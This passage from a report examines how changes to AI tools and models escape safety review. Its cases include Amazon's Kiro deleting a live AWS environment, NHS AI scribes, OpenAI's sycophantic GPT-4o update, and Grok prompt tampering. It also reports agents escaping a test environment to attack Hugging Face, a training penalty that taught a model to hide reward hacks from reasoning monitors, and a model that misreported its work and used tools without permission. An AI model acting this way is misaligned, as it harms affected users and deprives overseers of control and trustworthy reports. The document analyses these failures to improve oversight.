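In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer was interrupted for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Customers of Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use the service to track their spending. Engineers had allowed Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that can act by itself, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

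Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon said the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

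The two accounts can both be true, because a tool's permissions determine what damage it can do, and what it does with them determines whether the damage happens. A reviewer could have asked beforehand what the most destructive action was that Kiro could take with an engineer's permissions, and who would have to approve it. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as human operators and that no second person had to approve their changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review would have been sensible even without AI, but adding it suggests that a check was missing when the company let Kiro work on a live service.

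Amazon and several employees also disagree about whether there was a second AWS incident. The employees told the Financial Times that there had been at least two, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

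Amazon's retail website had larger problems. In early March 2026, the site and app failed for nearly six hours, and shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a software deployment error. Roytburg describes the outage as one of four incidents of the highest severity in a week. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting.

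A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and someone had removed the reference to generative AI from the later one before the meeting, according to Roytburg.

Amazon disputed this too. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon described the meeting as routine.

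Even by Amazon's account, the tool had changed how the engineer looked up information. An engineer who opens an old wiki page can see its date and may doubt it, but an AI tool that answers confidently from the same page can hide how old the information is. Reviewing AI-written code would not catch this problem, because the engineer made the change.

The new sign-off rule is also disputed. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Fortune (2026) also reported the requirement, as one of several extra guardrails. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers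 had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Amazon's denial might be compatible with this rule if the rule applied to everyone who changed those systems, whether or not they used AI.

The two versions of the rule would catch different changes. Requiring sign-off for "AI-assisted" changes relies on engineers to describe their own work correctly, and the engineer who followed the wiki advice might honestly have said that no AI had written the code. The other version requires two reviews for every change to a critical system, so it applies according to what a change could break. This is closer to the nuclear industry's approach and much harder to avoid by accident, but it also slows down harmless changes.

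It is uncertain how far the pursuit of efficiency contributed. Roytburg counts about 30,000 corporate layoffs at Amazon between October 2025 and January 2026, and cites a June 2025 memo in which the chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected AI to bring "efficiency gains" and reduce the number of employees the company needed. Jassy later attributed the October cuts to culture. Engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused more outages. Amazon did present AI as a source of savings, but no published document shows that this caused a particular change to escape review. A simpler explanation for the December outage is that no rule required a second person to review the change.

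These were commercial failures, and the published accounts mention no injuries. They are relevant because Amazon is a highly capable software company with a long-standing procedure for investigating errors, yet its engineers gave an AI tool access to a live service before the company had decided how to supervise it.

### AI scribes in the NHS

An AI scribe transcribes a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts a note from it. The NHS calls these products ambient voice technology. Many also write referral letters, suggest the codes that classify a diagnosis, or fill in parts of the patient's record.

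The main attraction of AI scribes is the time they could save. NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, an overview for hospital boards, presents them as an opportunity to improve patient care and "enhance clinical efficiency and productivity". According to the July 2026 letter, they are expected to make room for extra appointments and so help reduce waiting times. This is a fair description, since clinicians spend a lot of time typing. But the patient's record also passes information between clinicians, so a tool that writes the record affects treatment even if its purpose is clerical.

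In April 2025, NHS England promoted the technology and set minimum standards for it. By June it had found that many clinicians were using products that did not meet those standards. Its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote that several such products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", in a letter quoted by Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The letter ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025). The local hospital trust, the general practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product.

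BusinessCloud reported that several of the unapproved scribes had come in on free trials or without formal commissioning. A doctor who signs up for a free trial may have combined two of the five routes, using a tool without the employer's approval in a pilot with no end date. The published extracts of the letter do not quantify "widely", so the letter is good evidence of the practice but not of its scale.

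### DCB0129 and DCB0160

England already required a safety review of digital products in health and adult social care under two clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two fit together.

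DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, which must identify the ways its product could harm patients, reduce those risks, and keep doing so after it changes the product or learns of an incident. DCB0160 applies to the organisation that uses the product, which must assess the risks in its own setting when it introduces, updates and retires the product, and while the product is in use. Each organisation must do its own DCB0160 assessment, even if another hospital has already assessed the same scribe. A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, must do the work. The result is a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe enough to use.

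An AI scribe that performs well in a quiet consulting room may perform badly in an emergency department where four people talk at once. The manufacturer's safety case may not cover that department, so the hospital's own safety case must cover it. For example, the scribe's summary might assign one patient's allergy to another. The hospital would have to record that hazard, decide how to prevent it and monitor whether the safeguard works.

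DCB0160 is this section's closest equivalent to the MOC rule for chemical plants, and its trigger is better designed. According to NHS England's guidance on scribes, the safety requirements apply to all digital products for use in the NHS. The trigger therefore doesn't depend on whether a product counts as a medical device or on what the supplier claims it is for. The requirements also explicitly cover updates, so a supplier's new model falls within the standard.

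Compliance with the two standards is poor. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 204 replied. Those that gave a number reported 14,747 digital tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Of the tools with data on safety documents, 17.3 per cent had a safety case under both standards and 70.1 per cent had none under either. The median organisation had fully assured 25.6 per cent of its tools, more than the overall 17.3 per cent, which suggests that organisations with many tools assured a smaller share of them.

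These figures cover every kind of digital tool, so they do not give a rate for AI. They also depend on the quality of each organisation's records. Hospital trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 tools, a range too wide to reflect real differences alone. Someone may have considered safety even where a document is missing, but nobody can check their reasoning. Even allowing for these limits, most tools have no paperwork to show that the legal duty was met, so the duty is not working as a barrier to their use.

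In August 2026, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* described a study in which researchers re-examined the replies to find out why organisations fail to comply. They identified poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, ineffective assurance processes and a habit of adding the safety officer's role to someone's existing job. Some organisations could not answer the original request because they had no central list of their digital tools, and nobody can reassess a tool after an update without knowing that the organisation uses it.

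Trusts had on average the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers, and in the first study they reported an average of 107 tools, or about 82 per officer. With 220 working days in a year, an officer would have fewer than three days a year for each tool, including all its updates. The true figure is probably lower, because most officers also have other duties. General practices are in a worse position. SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, advised that it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer, and that many of the regional NHS boards that might help could not yet do so consistently.

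Lack of knowledge matters as much as lack of time. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the letter about scribes showed that many clinicians were unaware of their legal obligations for digital tools. Both worked on the compliance study and draw partly on their commercial work in this field, so their article is not independent confirmation. But their claim fits the replies to the information requests. Some organisations refused to answer under exemptions meant for crime prevention or for health and safety, and the researchers took this as a sign that these organisations had misunderstood what clinical safety means.

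No central body monitors compliance with the two clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. NHS England keeps a national registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. Its *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves all assurance and decisions to the local organisation. NHS England is also reviewing the two standards, as its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and general practices, to enforce the standards.

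### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Device law adds a second possible review, and whether it applies depends on the product's intended purpose. British regulations define this by what the manufacturer states on its labels, in its instructions and in its advertising. If the stated purpose includes diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, the product is a medical device. The MHRA guidance of July 2026 applies this test to scribes with worked examples, including these:

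| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
| Does exactly the same, but the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" | Yes |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record, for the clinician to check | No |
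| Summarises and offers "insights" with suggested diagnoses, despite a disclaimer | Yes |
| Saves its notes without a clinician's review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

The second and third rows describe software with identical functions but different advertising. A scribe comes under medical device law if its supplier claims that it benefits patients, but not if the supplier describes it only as a way to save time. Efficiency framing can therefore affect whether the law applies, as well as mislead a busy screener, because the supplier's description is part of the legal test.

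The regulator limits how far a supplier can exploit this. A disclaimer does not help if the sales material makes medical claims, and the maker must design the product to keep to its stated purpose. This is hard to do with a language model. NHS England warns that a user may be able to type an instruction that takes a scribe beyond its purpose. For example, a clinician might ask a summarising tool what the consultation missed, which is a request for clinical advice, and the tool may well provide it. Under the MHRA guidance, such misuse does not by itself make the product a medical device.

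The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects that these tools not only record a consultation but also select what is important enough to include in the summary. For example, a patient who has come about a painful knee might mention some tightness in the chest on the way out. A summary that omits the tightness makes no recommendation, but the next doctor to read the record will have no reason to ask about it. The regulator answers that a clinician reviews the summary first. The College has the better argument on this point, because review works well for catching wrong statements, but a clinician can spot an omission only by remembering the conversation at the end of a clinic with twenty other patients.

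The case for regulating AI scribes as medical devices is weaker because the lowest class, Class I, does not require certification by an outside body. Only Class IIa and above do. Until the new guidance, NHS England held that any scribe that summarised needed at least Class I status, and a 2025 notice made this a condition of joining its supplier registry. A Class I scribe could therefore reach a hospital without any independent body having tested it. Class I status does require the manufacturer to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Losing those duties is significant for a tool whose errors appear only in use.

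The change also shows how unstable a classification can be. A summarising scribe without device status was non-compliant in June 2025, but the same software could meet device law in August 2026. Clinicians have little help in working out how a product is classified, according to the preprint *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*. DCB0160 applied throughout, so a trust with a sound safety case would have needed to change little when the regulator published its view.

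### Time saved and errors made

A unit at Great Ormond Street Hospital ran an NHS pilot of AI scribes at nine sites across London between May 2024 and April 2025. Documentation time fell by 51.7 per cent, according to a report on the pilot cited in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. At that rate, a note that took six minutes would take just under three, which would save a clinician who sees 20 patients a day about an hour.

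Time saved does not measure accuracy, and the two can conflict. Clinicians have to check each note the tool drafts, and they save more time when they check it quickly. A hospital that judges the tool by documentation time alone will therefore record its best results from clinicians who barely read the notes.

NHS England's guidance lists the errors to look for but doesn't give their rates. A scribe may mistranscribe an unfamiliar accent or a rapid list of drugs, leave something out, or record a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. Even a low error rate can add up. As an invented example, suppose that 1 draft in 100 contains an error that could affect treatment, and that clinicians catch four out of five of these. A clinician who sees 20 patients a day would miss one about every 25 working days, and a trust with 500 such clinicians would miss 20 a day. Handwritten and typed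 notes contain errors too, so the useful comparison is between notes made with and without the scribe. The guidance tells hospitals to audit their notes independently of the supplier, which would let them measure the actual rates.

### Missing rules and misleading descriptions

The cases in this section escaped review for different reasons, and efficiency framing explains only some of them.

| Case | How it escaped review | Part played by efficiency framing |
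|---|---|---|
| Lift firm's email summaries or model update (invented) | Out of scope of the firm's own approvals; misclassified where the law requires a risk assessment | Small, since nobody has to describe the change at all |
| Kiro's access to a live AWS service | Out of scope, if no rule required peer review | None shown |
| Amazon engineer's use of AI advice | Probably out of scope, since safeguards were not yet settled | Possible, through pressure to adopt AI |
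| NHS tool without a DCB0160 safety case | Skipped, or misclassified by staff who did not know that the standard applied | Probably secondary to lack of staff and knowledge |
| Scribe that a clinician adopts without approval | Skipped, or misclassified as a personal aid | Plausible, because saving time is the reason to use it |
| Summarising scribe under device law since July 2026 | Out of scope | Direct, because the stated purpose decides |

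In offices and software teams, the usual problem is that no internal rule requires anyone to consider safety. A manager can describe a new tool fully and honestly without triggering a review. Better descriptions would help only if someone had the job of reading them and the authority to block the tool.

The NHS had such a rule. It was legally binding and applied even when a tool was presented as an efficiency upgrade, yet most of the NHS's digital tools still lacked the required documents. Pressure to raise productivity may also have contributed. NHS planning requires a 2 per cent improvement in productivity every year, which, according to the follow-up study, conflicts with careful assurance. A trust under that pressure can acknowledge that a scribe needs a safety case but start using it before the case is written, leaving that work to an officer who has 81 other tools to assess.

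## Model updates and internal use at AI companies

A hospital that uses an AI scribe should reassess it when the supplier updates the model, but only the supplier knows exactly what changed. AI companies update their models much more often than they launch new ones. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year without changing its name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

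### What can change without a new product

A company can change a model's weights, its instructions, its tools and permissions, or the group of employees who use it. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and further training alters them. The instructions, often called a system prompt, are text the company puts in front of every conversation, and an employee can rewrite them in minutes. Tools and permissions determine what the model can act on, as the Cost Explorer outage at Amazon illustrated. The group of employees matters because a model's mistakes will reach far fewer systems when three researchers are testing it than when it writes code for the whole company, even if its weights are the same.

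The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards already in place. The table compares the framework's examples of such deployments with the four kinds of change.

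| What changes | Does the framework list it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, for every frontier model that OpenAI releases; for an update, if capability rises unexpectedly far |
| Instructions | No |
| Tools and permissions | Only if a significant new feature makes the earlier assessment out of date |
| Internal users | An agent used only inside the company counts if it substantially advances what AI can do; giving more staff the same model is not listed |

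The framework deals with severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It is reasonable to leave out the system prompt, because rewording a prompt rarely makes a model better at biology. But the review of changes in how a model behaves toward users then depends on other, less formal procedures.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has called for a safety review before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. Anthropic used to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective training computation or six months' worth of further tuning. Its February 2026 policy commits it to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

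OpenAI's rules changed during 2026. In May it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as an explanation of how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). This document relies on the laws' thresholds for training computation, while the Preparedness Framework does not. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's announcement that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. The safeguards for models used inside the company include close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

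### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also said the model outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

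The decision can be defended. If OpenAI had already assessed a more capable model and found its safeguards adequate, a weaker model was unlikely to introduce a new catastrophic risk. OpenAI may also have tested the model without publishing a report.

However, "frontier" describes how a model compares with others, not what it will do or who will rely on it. A less capable model can still be more likely to follow a harmful request or invent facts. The label also affected testing, as well as whether there would be a report. OpenAI's description of its procedures that May limited checks for severe risks to "potentially frontier models", and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to frontier models and risky new product features. "Frontier" therefore worked much like "minor" on a plant's screening form, and OpenAI itself wrote the definition that put GPT-4.1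 out of scope.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT's users to an updated GPT-4o that proved noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

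OpenAI did not publish the weightings, but invented numbers show how this can happen. The totals below are weighted averages of the two signals.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer at 20 per cent and the flattering one at 40 per cent, even though the answers and what the two signals measure have not changed.

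OpenAI tested the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated evaluations measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Expert staff talked to the model. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, focused on harm a malicious user might do. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people use and rate them.

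The automated behavioural evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Managers had to weigh the experts' vague doubts against the positive results, and they decided to release the model, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

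The A/B test was particularly poor evidence on this point because it measured whether people liked a model that training had pushed towards being likeable. The test shared a bias with the new reward signal, so it could not independently check that signal.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was an unplanned change to a product that a huge number of people used. Any requirement to review prompt changes would therefore need an emergency route so that it doesn't delay urgent fixes.

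The company concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its process. It promised to block launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

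Some of these changes lasted. In the safety report for GPT-5.1, a later update, OpenAI described adding mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before release.

OpenAI did review the GPT-4o update, but it asked the wrong questions and had no rule that let an expert's doubt outweigh a good score. Efficiency framing seems to have played no part, since the company judged the update by whether people liked it. The testers look wiser in hindsight than they did in April, when their remarks were mostly about style. A company that blocked every update that felt slightly off would release very few, so OpenAI's new test for sycophancy is probably more useful than its promise to listen more closely to testers.

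### Edits to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policies.

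xAI already had a review step for prompt changes. It said that the process "was circumvented in this incident", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. By xAI's own account, then, this was a skipped review. It was also the second such explanation in three months. In February the chatbot had briefly censored certain sources, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change then too, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

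The company said it would add extra checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and keep a team on duty around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. Only the extra checks can stop an edit before it takes effect. If the software blocks a new prompt until a second person has approved it, an employee in a hurry cannot skip the review. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders notice a bad instruction if the published text matches the one in use, but by then Grok may already be following it.

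The measures did not prevent a worse failure that July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had left faulty instructions active for 16 hours. This time it did not accuse anyone of evading a review. Requiring a second person's approval prevents one person from acting alone, but the reviewer still has to predict what an instruction will do, which is hard to judge by reading it.

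### Google's misplaced training penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training change that nobody decided to make. Google uses penalties in training to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one run, the penalty accidentally also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

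Developers read this reasoning, or have software read it, to catch bad behaviour. It is therefore a safeguard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for what the penalty did to it, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
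| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26 per cent increase also holds for the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often.

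The figures come from a small run that did not contribute to any product. Google presented them as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same mistake in a larger run could matter a good deal, because companies increasingly depend on monitoring models' reasoning as a safeguard. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed wider use of this monitoring among its main new protections.

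A screening form would not have caught the accident, because the staff filling it in would have described only the penalty they meant to apply. A company needs to test the safeguard after each training run, for instance by checking whether the model's reasoning still reveals shortcuts that other evidence shows it took. Similarly, the safety valves at Flixborough no longer protected the plant even though nobody had touched them.

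### Internal deployment

AI companies traditionally did most of their safety checks just before releasing a model to the public. This timing suits risks from customers, such as someone seeking help with a cyberattack. It does less to address risks from the company's own use of the model, which can begin months before release and may involve access to source code, training systems and the weights of other models.

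In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that act by themselves over many steps. Agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's customers played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack.

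OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, network access and permissions in its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. This requirement would apply before the model was deployed internally or released. OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI.

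### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later tuning. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under the act, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. It must publish a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Internal use does not trigger that report, but the act addresses internal use in three other ways:

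- The company's published framework must explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company.
- The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
- The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

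This is considerably more than OSHA requires of an office, but the company controls the most important definitions. The act does not define "extensively", and the company decides in its own framework when a model counts as substantially modified. OSHA's laboratory standard has the same weakness, since the employer decides which experiments need approval. Large developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives them some incentive to keep their promises vague.

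The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is easier to measure than to justify, because two models with the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of it if one company trains more efficiently. Giving a model a dangerous new permission also doesn't increase its training compute, so the threshold doesn't account for that risk.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since July 2025, companies have been able to show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

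Companies that sign must carry out lighter evaluations during development at points they set in advance, which can be dates, stages of training, amounts of computation or changes in who has access. They must make a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market, and another if they have reasonable grounds to think that their argument for its safety no longer holds. Further training or access to new tools could give them such grounds. If a company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

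This rule is the closest to management of change (MOC) of the rules for AI companies described here. It covers tools as well as weights, and it requires the review to come before the change. But a plant must review every change to its equipment or procedures that is not a replacement in kind, whereas an AI company must review a change only if it suspects that the change undermines its safety argument. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it might well not have suspected this. The code also focuses on very large harms, and it is doubtful that flattery would count as one.

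Companies disclose their internal use of a model mainly in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It is due when the model goes on the market, so a company may not file one for a model it never sells.

### Does research fall outside the AI Act?

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this puts test environments like OpenAI's outside the law's scope. The argument has a solid basis in the text, but oddly, the law would then apply least to a company's newest and least understood models.

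One answer to this argument is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that break into another company's systems are plainly no longer in a simulation. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape does not obviously fit that definition. A better answer is that the act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. Also, further tests of a model already on the market are not tests before marketing, though a company may reply that each unreleased version is a new model.

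The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No court has yet ruled on how far the exclusion reaches in a case like this, but the Commission may soon have to take a position.

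The PSM standard avoids this problem because its thresholds depend on the chemicals a plant holds, whether or not the plant has sold anything. Sales are a poor test for AI too, since a company's research model may be more capable than anything it sells.

### How often to reassess

Several of these rules set reporting intervals in months. Summaries under SB 53 are due every three months, Anthropic's risk reports every three to six, and updates on the most capable models under the EU code generally every six. How much a model can change between reports depends on how fast the company is improving it.

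METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, the models change as much in six months as they previously did in a year, so Anthropic would have to review them every three months instead of every six to keep the amount of change between reviews constant. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

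The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, and danger may not grow in proportion to ability, but it still weakens the case for relying on dates alone. A calendar rule catches slow drift that nobody would report, but it should accompany a rule triggered by events, such as a new permission, a jump in test scores or new evidence of danger. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI had preliminary signs that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in its framework. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September, which made stronger safeguards compulsory.

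### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for *The Wall Street Journal*, that it was less honest with users about what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

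Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Jain linked the problem to the model's greater persistence, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Describing the upgrade as "finishes more work without supervision" would have been accurate and attractive, but would have left out the reason not to release it.

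This is strong evidence that a review can stop a valuable product at a leading AI company, even when the change would save its users time. In April 2025, the GPT-4o testers had only an impression to weigh against good scores, but this time OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question and was willing to block a launch over the results.

OpenAI cancelled the release in unusual circumstances, though. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and its president was due at a White House event on AI the next day. A company under that much scrutiny has more reason than usual to listen to its testers, so this case does not establish whether the same test results would stop a release in a quieter year. OpenAI also made the decision alone, under its own standard, and did not need a regulator's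 approval. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

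## What a hazard analysis of an AI tool involves

OpenAI was able to stop GPT-6.1 Astra because it already had tests for the behaviour that made the model unsafe. An organisation that buys an AI tool first has to work out which behaviour to test for, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis. Researchers have recently tried three of the established safety engineering methods on AI: the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

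### One tool, two arrangements

Suppose a plant's inspectors read 1,000 records a month, each with measurements and notes on a pipe or vessel. Twenty of the records show a real defect, and the inspectors miss 10 per cent of these, or two a month. The plant then buys an AI tool that flags 95 per cent of the defects. These numbers, and all later ones about this tool, are illustrative.

The plant could use the tool as a filter, so that inspectors read only the records it flags. They would find 20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 17.1 defects a month and miss 2.9. Or the inspectors could keep reading every record and use the tool as an independent second check. A defect would then escape only if both missed it, so about 20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1 defects would escape each month.

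Although the tool is more accurate than the inspectors, using it as a filter increases the number of missed defects by nearly half, because the tool and an inspector must both catch a defect. If the tool were used as a second reader, only one of them would need to catch it. Even a perfect filter would only bring the plant back to two missed defects, unless inspectors read more carefully when they have fewer records. They might, but to break even with the current tool they would have to miss about 5 per cent of the flagged defects instead of 10.

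The figure of 0.1 assumes that when the tool flags a record an inspector has passed, a fresh check is always correct. If that check also misses one defect in ten, about 0.3 defects would escape in total, still far fewer than two.

Suppose the tool also flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound records, or 49. If it is used as a filter, inspectors read 68 records instead of 1,000. If it is used as a second reader, they still read all 1,000 and recheck about 50. The filter is riskier, but it is the arrangement that saves labour, and probably the one a plant has in mind when it buys the tool as an efficiency upgrade. Describing the tool as "95 per cent accurate, cuts reading by 93 per cent" would be efficiency framing, because it omits that nobody will read the other 932 records.

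### HAZOP

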